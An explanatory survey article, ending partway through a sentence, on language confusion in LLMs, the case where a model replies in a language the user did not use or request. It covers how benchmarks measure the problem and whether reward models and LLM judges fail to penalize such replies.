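# Judges that fail to penalize replies in the wrong language

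## What is a wrong-language reply, and how often do models give one?

A wrong-language reply is an answer that a language model writes, wholly or partly, in a language the user neither used nor asked for. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, learn from text in many languages, with far more English than any other. They usually answer a Turkish question in Turkish, but occasionally they answer in English or switch to English partway through. Developers train these models partly on grades that other models give to their answers. If the grades don't fall when the language is wrong, this training does nothing to correct the problem, and if English answers get better grades than Turkish ones, it may make the problem more common.

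*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) reports an extreme case. A team at the AI company Cohere gave Llama 3 70B Instruct, a chat model that Meta released in 2024, 100 questions written in Korean by native speakers, including one about what concrete consists of. None of the replies was entirely in Korean, and the model tended to answer in English. An English reply is useless to a Korean speaker who can't read English, though one who reads it well might not mind.

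### Language confusion and its lookalikes

Marchisio and colleagues named the fault "language confusion" and sorted it by extent. Confusion is at the reply level when a model answers an Arabic question entirely in English, at the line level when some lines are in Arabic and others are not, and at the word level when a stray foreign word or phrase appears inside an Arabic sentence. The stray words need not be English. *TLPO* (Choo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Samsung SDS, shows a reply by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to a Korean prompt in which Ukrainian words appear in the middle of the Korean. The fault is older than chat assistants. Machine translation researchers have long called it "off-target" or "accidental" translation, as *Large Language Models are Easily Confused* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out.

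Foreign words in a reply are often not errors. Bilingual speakers alternate between languages on purpose, which linguists call code-switching, and a model that does the same with a user who writes that way has made no mistake. Japanese writers normally type "AI" in Latin letters, and loanwords are part of the language that borrowed them. A Hindi explanation of a Python program has to include Python code, whose keywords are English words. A Turkish speaker who asks for a cover letter in English expects the letter to be in English. Chen and colleagues account for most of these cases by using "confusion" only for text that is neither in the language the user wanted nor in one that suits the context. No definition settles every case, however. A technical answer in Korean with English terms scattered through it may be exactly how a Korean engineer would write, or the model may be wrongly switching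 to English.

Whether a reply is in the wrong language therefore depends on the expected language, the language the answer should be in. This is the user's own language unless they ask for another. Most users never state it; for example, they ask a question in Turkish without adding that they want the answer in Turkish. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025), which presents a method for steering models toward the right language, accordingly counts a reply as confused when it departs from the language the user requested "explicitly or implicitly", or when it changes language partway through. The implicit request is harder to interpret when the user mixes languages, such as by asking in Hindi about an English email. *OLA* (2026) treats those conversations as a separate problem because the model must first infer the expected language from context and conversational cues.

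Developers' published guidelines for their models partly cover which language a reply should be in. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) gives the example of an operator, meaning a business that builds a product on the model, that has instructed Claude to "Respond only in formal English and do not use casual language", and a user who then writes in French. Claude should consider whether the operator wanted formality and didn't think of French speakers, or wanted English for everyone. If the operator's other instructions don't help, Claude might answer formally in both languages. Anthropic also lets operators stop users from changing the language Claude replies in. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (April 2025 version) has a more general rule that the assistant should look past the literal wording of an instruction to the intent and context behind it, including unstated goals. It also ranks a developer's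 instructions above a user's. Under these rules, a question in Turkish should get an answer in Turkish unless a developer has asked for something else.

An English answer to a French question can be correct if the operator required English. A grader that is given the question and answer but not the operator's instructions cannot determine whether English was required.

### Reward models, LLM judges and preference training

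A reward model takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number as a score. To build one, developers collect pairs of replies to the same prompt, have people mark the better reply in each pair, and train the model until the better reply tends to score higher. Christiano and colleagues introduced the approach in 2017, and Ouyang and colleagues used it in 2022 to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as Choo and colleagues recount. Accuracy, tone, length and language can all affect the score, but a developer cannot tell from the score alone how much the language contributed, if anything.

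An LLM judge is an ordinary language model prompted to grade replies. In single-score grading, the prompt contains the user's question, one reply and some criteria, and the judge returns a mark, for instance from 1 to 10. It has to decide how many marks to deduct from a sensible answer in the wrong language. In pairwise grading, the judge compares two replies to the same question and picks the better one, which can mean deciding whether a slightly more detailed answer in English beats a plainer one in Turkish. Anyone can read and edit the judge's written criteria, which is not true of a reward model, though a judge may also apply criteria that nobody wrote down. The word "evaluator" covers both reward models and LLM judges.

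Preference training uses such verdicts to change a model. The model being trained is called the policy, a probability distribution over the replies it might give to a prompt. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the policy writes replies, a reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of reply more probable and low-scoring kinds less probable. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) draws several replies to one prompt and compares each reply's score with the scores of the others. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on pairs of better and worse replies, without a separate reward model, and raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. In all three methods, the policy learns about reply language only from the scores or pairs.

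### How the Language Confusion Benchmark works

Marchisio and colleagues built the Language Confusion Benchmark to measure how often models reply in the wrong language. It covers 15 languages: English, German, Russian, French, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Turkish, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese, Korean, Japanese, Vietnamese and Indonesian. The benchmark has 2,600 monolingual prompts, where the user expects an answer in the language of the prompt. It also has 4,500 cross-lingual prompts, which are in English and tell the model to reply in one of the other 14 languages ("Reply in Turkish"). Some prompts come from native speakers, some from machine translations that fluent speakers corrected, and some from real conversations with ChatGPT. For the cross-lingual part, the team also collected long, demanding prompts with a median length of 159 words. They removed prompts that could be answered in one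 word and prompts that called for code, equations or lists, which keeps out most replies that could be mistaken for wrong-language replies.

A program splits each reply into lines and runs fastText, a small and fast language identifier, on every line of more than four words. The authors decided against using LLMs because they are expensive and were not accurate enough at the word level. In a 2023 study, LLMs detecting code-switched words reached F1 scores of only 79 to 86, where 100 means no misses and no false alarms. Those were older models, but the scores are still relevant when an LLM judge has to notice such words without being told to look for them.

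The team wrote its own rules for detecting single words in the wrong language. In replies that should be in Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian or Chinese, the program looks for lower-case English dictionary words. In replies that should be in a Latin-alphabet language, it looks only for non-Latin characters. So an English word in a Hindi reply counts as an error, but the same word in a Turkish reply does not.

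Three figures come out of this. The line-level pass rate (LPR) is the share of replies in which every line is in the expected language. The word-level pass rate (WPR) takes the replies that passed the line check and gives the share of them that contain no wrong word. The language confusion pass rate (LCPR) is the harmonic mean of the two:

LCPR = 2 × LPR × WPR / (LPR + WPR)

Suppose a model gives 200 replies. Twenty contain at least one line in the wrong language, so LPR is 180/200, or 90%. Of the remaining 180, nine contain a word in the wrong language, so WPR is 171/180, or 95%. LCPR is then 2 × 0.90 × 0.95 / 1.85, or 92.4%. The share of replies with no wrong-language text is lower, at 171/200, or 85.5%. The harmonic mean is useful when one of the rates is very low. Suppose a model answers 99 out of 100 Arabic questions in English. Its LPR is 1%, but its WPR is 100%, because the one reply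 that passes the line check contains no English words. Its LCPR is about 2%, which fairly reflects how rarely it answers in Arabic.

The rule is strict, since one line in the wrong language fails the whole reply. But the team let each model write at most 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so a reply that would change language in its fifth paragraph would still pass.

### Results for the models of 2024

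The table shows average line-level pass rates, in percent, for some of the models that Marchisio and colleagues tested, along with the monolingual figures for Turkish and Hindi.

| Model | Monolingual average | Turkish | Hindi | Cross-lingual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Instruct | 48.3 | 33.0 | 1.0 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 46.0 | 18.0 | 23.0 | 30.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 99.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 81.4 |
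| Mistral Large | 69.9 | 71.0 | 19.0 | 58.2 |
| Command R | 98.6 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 68.1 |
| Command R+ (August 2024) | 99.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 89.8 |
| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 92.4 |

These figures are dated, and rates changed quickly even within 2024. Llama 3 replied in the user's language less than half the time on average. Its rate was 98.3% in Spanish but only 31.0% in German, so a shortage of training text can't be the only cause. Llama 3.1, released the same year, scored 99.0%, so the problem was evidently fixable.

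The benchmark has little left to measure in the best models' monolingual scores. Models that average near 99% also score between 98.5% and 100% on English prompts, where a switch of language is unlikely, so some of the missing point is presumably fastText's own error. These models all score lower in Indonesian, between about 92% and 97%. Indonesian is closely related to Malay, and the classifier confusing the two is a more likely explanation than a weakness shared by models from Meta, Cohere and OpenAI. For GPT-4o on short questions in a major language, the true rate of wrong-language replies in 2024 was therefore probably below 1%.

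Models did worse in the cross-lingual tests. When told to answer in Korean, even Llama 3.1 did so only 51.5% of the time, and for Japanese the figure was 59.4%. GPT-4o passed 97.6% of the time on ordinary user prompts but 82.1% on the long, complex ones. The team sorted the complex prompts by length and found no clear pattern, so they attributed the drop to complexity. Command R passed about 85% of the time when the language request stood alone at the start or end of the prompt, but 69% when it was part of a sentence, such as a request to write an essay in Korean.

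The company that built the benchmark also makes the Command models, so an independent check is useful. Chen and colleagues ran a different language identifier, Lingua, on the benchmark data for eight of the models and computed their own measure, which looks at how a model's output is spread across expected and unexpected languages instead of passing or failing each reply. At the line level, their measure tracks LPR closely, with a correlation of −0.83 (negative because theirs rises with confusion). The model families ranked in the same order, with Command and GPT models showing less confusion than Mistral and Llama models.

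### Rates for newer models

The best recent figures come from Choo and colleagues, who needed a baseline for a new training method. They tested four models as released: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B, Ministral-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B-IT. The expected language was Chinese, Arabic, Korean or Japanese. They checked words rather than lines, and a reply failed if any word contained characters from outside the expected language. They counted failures twice, first ignoring English words and then treating them as confusion too.

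On average, 96.68% of replies passed the first count and 63.27% passed the second, so about a third of all replies contained English but no other unwanted language. How serious that is depends on how much English they contained, and the breakdown by task gives a good idea of the amount. The figures below are percentages, averaged over the four models and four languages.

| Task | Replies that pass, English neutral | Replies that pass, English an error | Words that pass, English an error |
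|---|---|---|---|
| Language Confusion Benchmark, monolingual | 96.12 | 83.48 | 99.65 |
| Language Confusion Benchmark, cross-lingual | 93.66 | 43.88 | 78.05 |
| Instruction following, in the expected language | 97.52 | 84.94 | 98.41 |
| Exam questions, in the expected language | 98.15 | 43.66 | 58.26 |
| English math problems, instructions in the expected language | 97.97 | 60.42 | 77.17 |

On the monolingual prompts, about one reply in six failed the strict count, but only 0.35% of all words were in the wrong language. If the replies were of roughly equal length, about two words in every hundred were wrong in a failing reply. Many readers would not mind those, and some may be words a native speaker would have chosen. The detector had already exempted items such as capitalized words, units of measurement and web addresses. On the exam questions, 56% of replies failed and 42% of all words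 were wrong, so on the same assumption about length, about three-quarters of the words in a failing reply were wrong. Those replies were in English from the start or switched to it early on. The test asked the models to reason through each question in writing, so the replies were longer and more technical than an answer about concrete.

None of this can be compared directly with line-level pass rate (LPR), as results for the same small Llama model show. Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, found that its LPR was near perfect. By Choo and colleagues' word-based count, with English words not counted as errors, 14% of its replies to the benchmark's Korean prompts contained a word from a third language. Both results can be true, because a line classifier still labels a Korean line as Korean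 when it contains one Ukrainian word.

The four models are also small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the newest of them date from 2025. Researchers still use the benchmark. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026), a study of how examples in one language help a model with tasks in another, prioritizes measuring language confusion over task performance, on the grounds that there is nothing to assess if a model never produces text in the expected language. But comparable rates for the large commercial models of 2026 do not seem to be public. Given GPT-4o's results two years earlier, it would be surprising if those models often answered a short, plain question in the wrong language. The older results give much less reason for confidence about long prompts, prompts full of English material, and less common languages.

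### Why the fallback is usually English

An LLM writes one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one from a shortlist of the most likely tokens, called the nucleus. Language confusion begins when the software draws a token from the wrong language. Researchers call this step the confusion point.

Marchisio and colleagues examined confusion points, where a reply switches into the wrong language, in 15 replies that Command R wrote to Chinese prompts. Five of the replies contained English, at nine points among 1,500 tokens. The shortlist of candidate tokens held 3.56 tokens on average at a confusion point and 1.61 at other steps. Entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability spreads over the candidates, averaged 1.228 at confusion points and 0.356 elsewhere. In one case the English word "called" was only the third most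 likely continuation, but it had a probability of 22% and was sampled. This suggests that English gets in when the probability is spread over several candidates. Nine points is a small sample, but a second result supports the same explanation. When the team raised the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities, from 0 to 1, Command R's average word-level pass rate fell from 97.2% to 86.5%.

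Random sampling does not explain every wrong-language reply. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined Qwen3-8B on text chosen to provoke confusion. At the points where confusion occurred, the wrong-language token was the most likely one 56.74% of the time, so a model that always took its top choice would still have made the error. A token in the right language was among the top three in 99.29% of cases.

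Nie and colleagues traced that weight through the layers of Llama3-8B, a smaller version of the model that failed in Korean. They used a technique that shows which tokens the model would predict if it stopped at each layer. In the early and middle layers, English tokens led whatever the language of the prompt, even when the final answer came out correctly in Arabic or Turkish. In the last few layers, the expected language overtook English in good replies but not in bad ones. The team also tested how much a single token matters. At each confusion point, they replaced the offending token with the one that a multilingually tuned version of the same model would have written, then let Llama3-8B continue by itself. Its average line-level pass rate rose from 36.5% to 68.9%. The tuned version reached 96.8%, so one token accounts for perhaps half the gap, because after an English word the most likely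 next word is also English.

The tuned version's score suggests that the last stages of training have a large effect on how often a model replies in the wrong language, and the 2024 results are stronger evidence of this. Marchisio and colleagues compared chat models with the base models they were built from, in Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese. A base model has learned to continue text but has not been trained to follow instructions. Llama 3 70B had an average line-level pass rate of 94.7% in these six languages as a base model and 12.1% as a chat model. Llama 2 fell from 98.5% to 6.0%, while Cohere's Command R rose from 85.9% to 99.6%. A base model can score high without being useful, since it may stay in Korean without answering the question. Still, the Llama models could keep to Korean before instruction tuning, and afterwards they mostly did not. Marchisio and colleagues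 attribute the drop to tuning data that was mainly English, and their own tuning runs support this explanation.

Chen and colleagues hypothesize that the imbalance between languages in pretraining text is part of the cause, which is plausible. They also report more confusion in languages with non-Latin scripts, but their list includes Vietnamese and Indonesian, which both use the Latin alphabet, so script is at most a rough proxy for the real cause. The fallback language is not always English. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) reports that when researchers made Qwen2, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, forget certain material by training it only on English examples, it then answered mostly in Chinese, whatever the language of the question. Llama 2 showed no such confusion after the same treatment. One reasonable interpretation is that a model falls back on its dominant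 language, which for most models is English.

English text in the prompt makes models more likely to reply in English when they should use another language. Many assistants look up documents before they answer and add them to the prompt, a set-up called retrieval-augmented generation, and many of those documents are in English. In *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li, Xu and Xie (2025) tested Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with the question, instructions and worked examples all in one language, and changed only the language of the retrieved passages. The prompts explicitly told the models which language to use. For Chinese questions, 92.0% of replies were in Chinese when the passages were in Chinese, but only 68.4% were when the passages were in English. Wrong-language replies to Chinese questions were mostly in English even when the passages were in Arabic or Russian,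 so the models were not simply copying the language of the passages.

Li and colleagues argue that the models understood the questions perfectly well and switched to the wrong language only while writing. As part of their evidence, they translated the wrong-language replies back and found that overlap with the reference answers rose, for instance from 0.182 to 0.263 for Llama3-8B with Chinese questions and English passages. They also had GPT-4o check whether each answer agreed with the reference on the facts, regardless of language. Between 42% and 63% did, depending on the model and the languages. Many answers were therefore wrong on the facts as well, so the claim of perfect understanding is too strong, but many others clearly had the right content in the wrong language. In this test GPT-4o was an LLM judge told to ignore language, and it passed some answers that the person asking might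 not have been able to read.

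## Do judges and reward models mark down replies in the wrong language?

Judges do not always mark down a reply in the wrong language, even when the user has named the language. Raju, Jain and colleagues (2024) found this while building a benchmark at the AI company SambaNova Systems, which they describe in *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge*. They used GPT-4o to grade replies in pairs. In their example, the prompt asks for an answer in Hungarian to the question "How does the economy work?" One model answers in detail in English, with bulleted lists, and another answers concisely in Hungarian. GPT-4o rates the English answer higher.

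The team writes that the judge made such mistakes "at times", so the example shows that the problem exists but not how common it was. The English answer also has more detail, so language is not the only difference between the two. GPT-4o had a similar weakness when it judged code, where it seemed to prefer replies with long explanations even if the code was worse. The simplest explanation of the Hungarian case is that the judge gave more credit for the extra detail than it took off for the language, and it may have taken off nothing. Testing whether GPT-4o favors English itself would require two answers with the same content in different languages.

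Mistakes like this distort a leaderboard. The benchmark has 1,573 prompts in 14 categories, eight of which are languages, including Hungarian, Thai and Turkish. The judge compared answers from each of ten models with GPT-4o's, and a model's win rate is the share of comparisons it won. A win for an English answer counts as much as any other. A company choosing a model for Hungarian customers would look at the Hungarian win rate. Suppose that category has 100 prompts, all calling for answers in Hungarian, and a model answers 60 of them in English. If the judge gives it the win in 20 of those 60, its Hungarian win rate is 20 percentage points higher than if the judge had treated every English answer as a loss.

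Sixty English answers out of 100 is plausible for the models of the time. One of the ten models, Llama 3 70B Instruct, usually failed the cross-lingual tests of Marchisio and colleagues, though those tests did not include Hungarian.

Raju and colleagues dealt with the problem by prompting the judge to penalize replies in the wrong language. That works only if a team has noticed the mistake, and nobody can write such a rule into a reward model. It is therefore useful to know how evaluators score these replies without that instruction.

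### Pairs with foreign words inserted

The most direct measurement comes from *MM-Eval* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for evaluators. Each item has a prompt, a good reply and a worse one. An evaluator is correct if it prefers the good reply, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The main part of the benchmark has 4,981 items in 18 languages, divided into five subsets: math reasoning, chat, linguistics, safety and "Language Hallucination", the paper's name for unwanted mixing of languages.

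The Language Hallucination subset has 1,203 items in seven languages: Arabic, Bengali, Catalan, Spanish, Basque, Korean and Vietnamese. GPT-4o translated English prompts from three existing benchmarks, and authors who were native speakers corrected the translations. GPT-4o then wrote replies, which the authors improved or threw out. GPT-4o made the worse reply in each pair by inserting words from other languages into a good reply. The authors checked that the result looked like convincing language mixing.

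In the paper's printed example, a Basque prompt summarizes two reports on city parks and asks whether more parks are a good investment. The worse reply has ten insertions. Nine are in English, such as "urban green spaces" and "mental health", and one is "gestion", which is French, or Spanish without its accent. The insertions also make the Basque ungrammatical, because the English nouns lack the endings that Basque requires and, in one phrase, the word for "challenges" now comes after its adjectives instead of before them. An evaluator could pick the right reply because the other one reads badly, without detecting the English.

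The table gives each evaluator's accuracy, in percent, on this subset and on all five subsets together.

| Evaluator | Kind | Language Hallucination | All five subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | LLM judge | 53.7 | 51.0 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | LLM judge | 64.7 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4o | LLM judge | 69.2 | 69.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | LLM judge | 69.7 | 64.2 |
| Tulu v2.5 13B | Reward model | 70.8 | 64.6 |
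| Prometheus 2 8x7B | LLM judge | 72.7 | 68.4 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Reward model | 75.5 | 69.2 |
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | LLM judge | 82.6 | 74.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-8B | Reward model | 83.7 | 76.2 |
| OffsetBias-RM-8B | Reward model | 84.2 | 66.3 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | Reward model | 87.8 | 66.6 |
| Self-Taught-Evaluator 70B | LLM judge | 97.6 | 69.3 |

GPT-4o chose wrongly in about 370 of the 1,203 pairs, even though they should be easy to judge. The two replies in each pair are nearly identical except for the damage, and the damaged one has no compensating strengths.

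Because guessing already earns 50%, the lower scores look better than they are. Suppose an evaluator recognizes the damaged reply in a share *p* of the pairs and guesses in the rest. Its accuracy *a* is then

a = p + (1 − p) / 2, so p = 2a − 1.

By this conversion, GPT-3.5 Turbo detected the damaged reply in 7% of pairs, GPT-4o in 38%, GPT-4 in 65%, FsfairX in 76% and Self-Taught-Evaluator in 95%. The conversion is rough, since something may also lead an evaluator to prefer the damaged reply, but it shows more clearly how far apart the evaluators are.

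General ability as a judge explains little of this spread. GPT-4o is newer than the version of GPT-4 in the table but scored 13 points lower. Self-Taught-Evaluator leads on mixed languages but scored only 63.1% on the chat subset, which tests agreement with human preferences. On the linguistics subset, it scored 60.4%, compared with 91.7% for GPT-4. Its developers trained it only on synthetic data it had generated itself. Training on artificially worsened replies might help a judge on a test made of such replies, though that is a guess.

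All five reward models beat GPT-4o, and three of them also beat GPT-4, even though they are small (8 to 13 billion parameters) and were not told to look for foreign words. At least in this test, then, a reward model usually penalizes language mixing, which is good news for preference training. Accuracy records only which reply scored higher, so it doesn't show how large the penalty is.

Scores did not consistently rise with the amount of text a language has online. GPT-4o's scores ranged from 61.9% in Bengali to 75.8% in Arabic, with Basque at 62.7%, which suggests more trouble with languages that have less text online. But Skywork's reward model did better in Basque (86.1%) than in Vietnamese (78.9%), which has far more text. Each language had between 97 and 194 pairs, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

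The seven languages all have more online text than languages such as Amharic, and another part of MM-Eval suggests that evaluators do badly in languages with so little. Son and colleagues had evaluators score the same reading-comprehension tests in 122 languages, some intact and some scrambled into nonsense. In languages with little online text, intact tests scored lower and scrambled ones higher than in English. Prometheus 2 8x7B gave one intact test a 5 in English but a 1 in Malayalam, where it complained about a question on battery life that was not in the test. A judge that makes such mistakes cannot be relied on to notice a stray English phrase in a Malayalam reply, and if the rival reply is in English, the Malayalam one starts at a disadvantage.

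### Evaluators of 2025 and 2026

The evaluators in the table date from 2024, and newer ones do better on MM-Eval overall. In *M-Prometheus*, Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained a family of open multilingual judges on graded replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote directly in five non-English languages, along with graded translations and older English data. The largest judge, with 14 billion parameters, averaged 77.3% on MM-Eval, against 71.9% for a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. The team describes its judges as particularly strong on the Language Hallucination, linguistics and safety subsets, while the untuned Qwen2.5 models they started from were strongest on chat. Training on graded translations may have helped the judges detect language mixing, since a word left in the source language is an obvious fault in a translation.

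*Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports even higher averages: 77.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 82.2% for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B without any special training as a judge, and 87.5% for DIBJudge, which the researchers built on Qwen3-8B.

An average over the whole benchmark is weak evidence about one subset, as the table shows. FsfairX and OffsetBias score below GPT-4o overall but at least 15 points above it on mixed languages. Still, the counts of items per language put some limit on how badly the best new judges can be doing on that subset. The average that Zhang and colleagues report weights each of the 18 languages equally, and the Language Hallucination items make up about 22% of it. If DIBJudge had scored at chance on those items, it would have needed about 98% on everything else to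 average 87.5%, including the safety items, on which most of the 2024 evaluators scored near or below chance. So it almost certainly does better than chance on mixed languages, but we can't tell from the average whether it does better than FsfairX did in 2024.

### Korean replies that people had scored

MM-Eval's damaged replies are artificial, and it has no human scores to show how many marks a judge should deduct for a foreign phrase. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on real replies with human scores. (Guijin Son is the first author of both papers.) Its dataset, KUDGE, starts from 90 Korean instructions, written by hand, about subjects such as Korean history, food and politics. The team collected answers from 31 models and had two native speakers score each answer from 1 to 5. They dropped answers whose two scores were far apart and had LLM judges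 score the remaining 2,506.

The team checked 15% of these answers by hand and found 149 that contained non-Korean characters or sentences. If all 149 come from that sample (about 376 of the 2,506 answers), roughly 40% of the answers in it had some unwanted text. That is high even for 2024, but several of the 31 models were trained mainly for English. In one example, an answer about South Korea's low birth rate changes to English every few words. The team grouped another 105 answers separately as incomplete, for instance because the model refused to give an opinion. The example of an incomplete answer appears only in English, while most of the paper's other translations appear with the Korean original. It may therefore be an English reply to a Korean question, in which case the second group also contains wrong-language replies.

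To find out whether the judges had trouble with these answers, Son and colleagues took a judge's error on each answer, meaning its score minus the human score. They then compared the errors on the 149 answers with the errors on the full set, using the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible error *x*, the test takes the share of errors at or below *x* in each group and finds the largest difference between the two shares:

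D = maxₓ |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

If a judge gives at least one point too many to 20% of all answers, but to 45% of those with unwanted text, D is at least 0.25, which would be very unlikely to arise by chance with samples of this size.

The team found statistically significant differences, the largest for EXAONE-3.0-7.8B-Instruct, which the Korean company LG trained in both Korean and English. They list unwanted language among the errors that LLM judges fail to detect and penalize. They also found that EXAONE, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2-7B-Instruct tended to give higher scores than people did, while GPT-4o's errors were more balanced.

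By itself, a significant test result shows only that a judge's errors change on answers with foreign text, not that the judge becomes more lenient, because D would be just as large if the judge were much too harsh on them. The comparison is also a problem, because answers that drift into English often come from weak models and are probably bad in other ways. The smaller judges in KUDGE had trouble marking down bad answers of any kind, so they would overrate these answers even if they treated foreign text exactly as people do. Comparing these answers with all-Korean answers that had the same human scores would have separated leniency toward foreign text from leniency toward bad answers in general.

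The judges' instructions may also have contributed. The prompt for single answers included instructions to follow a rubric strictly and not to evaluate "in general". The prompt for pairs listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, but not the language of the reply.

Results on KUDGE also hint that one judge leans toward English. Prometheus 2 is a pair of open judges made by training two Mistral models on mostly English grading data. This training more than doubled their accuracy on KUDGE, from 20% to 46% for the smaller model. Son and colleagues examined the cases where only the judge or only its original Mistral model gave the right score. The text averaged 765.6 English characters when only Mistral was right and 673 when only Prometheus was right. They conclude that Prometheus favors answers that contain English or are written in it.

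The two averages differ by about 14%, which is weak evidence that Prometheus prefers English, though such a preference is plausible for a judge trained this way. Prometheus made more of its mistakes on texts with more English, but a wrong score can be too low as well as too high, so these mistakes might include English answers that it marked down too far. The smaller Mistral model also failed to give a score in the required format 64% of the time, so the cases where it was right and Prometheus was wrong may not be representative. On MM-Eval, both sizes of Prometheus 2 preferred the reply without foreign words more than half the time.

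Another experiment in the KUDGE paper helps explain why small reward models did so well on MM-Eval. A Korean annotator inserted false information into highly rated answers, for example by moving the start of Japanese colonial rule from 1910 to 1110. This left 54 answers with errors that all the reviewers could confirm. As in MM-Eval, each good answer is paired with a damaged copy, but here the damaged copy is still fluent Korean. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the three evaluators run on both tests.

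| Evaluator | Foreign words inserted (MM-Eval) | False information inserted (KUDGE) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.2 | 66.7 |
| OffsetBias-RM-8B | 84.2 | 42.6 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 87.8 | 38.9 |

GPT-4o did about equally well whether or not the damage was visible in the wording. The two reward models did far better than GPT-4o when it was visible, but scored below 50% on false information, which was not. There were only 54 pairs, so they could have been guessing on false information. These reward models seem to respond to how well a text reads, so they give a lower score to a Basque sentence with English nouns dropped into it. If so, their high accuracy on MM-Eval is little evidence that they would mark down a reply written entirely in good English.

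Judges also caught more of the errors in the same 54 false answers when they could compare two replies. In its written comments, GPT-4o identified the error in 9 answers when it scored them one at a time, and in 26 when it could compare each with the original. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 9 to 32. A judge that scores replies one at a time would probably miss more foreign words than the MM-Eval results for LLM judges suggest, because those results come from direct comparisons.

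### What these tests leave out

Accuracy on MM-Eval's damaged replies, which have foreign words inserted, could be too high or too low as an estimate for replies written entirely in the wrong language. The direction of the error may also differ between evaluators. The estimate could be too high because a fluent English answer to a Turkish question has no broken sentences, and a judge that reads English better than Turkish may find it clearer than an answer in Turkish. It could be too low because a few foreign phrases in a Basque text are easy to miss, while a whole reply in English is hard to overlook if the evaluator considers language at all. The Hungarian case concerns a complete reply, but it comes without a rate.

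MM-Eval also keeps everything else equal, which real comparisons do not. A wrong-language reply wins whenever the evaluator's penalty for the language is smaller than the extra credit it gives the reply for other qualities, such as detail. In MM-Eval the wrong-language reply earns no such extra credit, so an evaluator passes with any penalty, however small. In the Hungarian example the extra credit was large, and the penalty did not offset it. An evaluator could score 100% on MM-Eval and still prefer the English answer every time it contained one more useful sentence. Since models often write better in English than in Hungarian, the English answer will often earn extra credit in practice.

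Most multilingual benchmarks for evaluators cannot detect a failure to penalize replies in the wrong language. The best known is M-RewardBench, a translation of the English benchmark RewardBench into 23 languages. Both replies in a pair are translated into the same language, so language never distinguishes the better reply from the worse one, and an evaluator that ignored language could get every item right. GPT-4o scores about 86% on M-RewardBench, according to Pombal and colleagues. That is about 17 points above an earlier version's result for inserted foreign words. A reward model's M-RewardBench score therefore doesn't show whether it penalizes English answers to Turkish questions. Son and colleagues similarly criticize plain translation of existing benchmarks for overlooking code-switching and other problems that arise only with several languages.

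Researchers still build benchmarks this way. *Lost in Translation* (2026) introduces MM-JudgeBench, a large test for judges that process images as well as text, built by having Gemini 3 Pro translate all the items of existing benchmarks. Translation is useful because it takes little effort and makes results comparable across languages. To test whether judges penalize replies in the wrong language, researchers could leave some of the worse replies in English and translate the rest of the item.

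Some evaluations are designed to have the judge ignore language. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) tests how well models can tell whether an answer is correct when the question and answer may be in different languages. Its judge is the 14-billion-parameter M-Prometheus model, from a family that its developers call particularly strong at catching mixed languages. Under the rubric, the judge should not penalize code-switching or a reply in another language as long as the central fact is right. The judge gives a score from 1 to 5, and the study counts a 4 or 5 as correct.

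Ignoring the language of a reply is the right choice for a study of factual accuracy, because deducting marks for language would make correct answers look false. But even a judge that can recognize a wrong-language reply will not mark it down if the rubric forbids it. The study therefore notes that anyone who wants to know whether a reply was in the right language needs a separate label for that. Without one, a developer who reused these marks as a training reward would give the same reward to a correct English answer to a Turkish question as to a correct Turkish one.

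## Do judges prefer English when two answers say the same thing?

A judge that ignored language completely would give an English answer and a Korean answer the same mark whenever they said the same thing. Three studies of real judges seem to disagree about whether they favor English. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most judges do. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) found no such preference, and more wins for Chinese than for English. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) found that English gets some of the lowest scores of 23 languages. Much of the disagreement arises because the three studies measured different things.

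### Preference, flips and score shifts

The most direct measurement is cross-language preference, which is how often a judge chooses an English answer over an answer to the same question in another language. A flip rate is how often the judge changes its choice between two answers when the question and both answers are in Chinese instead of English. A score shift is the difference in marks when the judge grades one answer at a time, for example with the question and answer both in English and then both in Hindi.

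An evaluator can look biased on one of these measures and fair on another. Write s(*q*, *a*) for the score it gives to some fixed content when the question is in language *q* and the answer in language *a*. Suppose that

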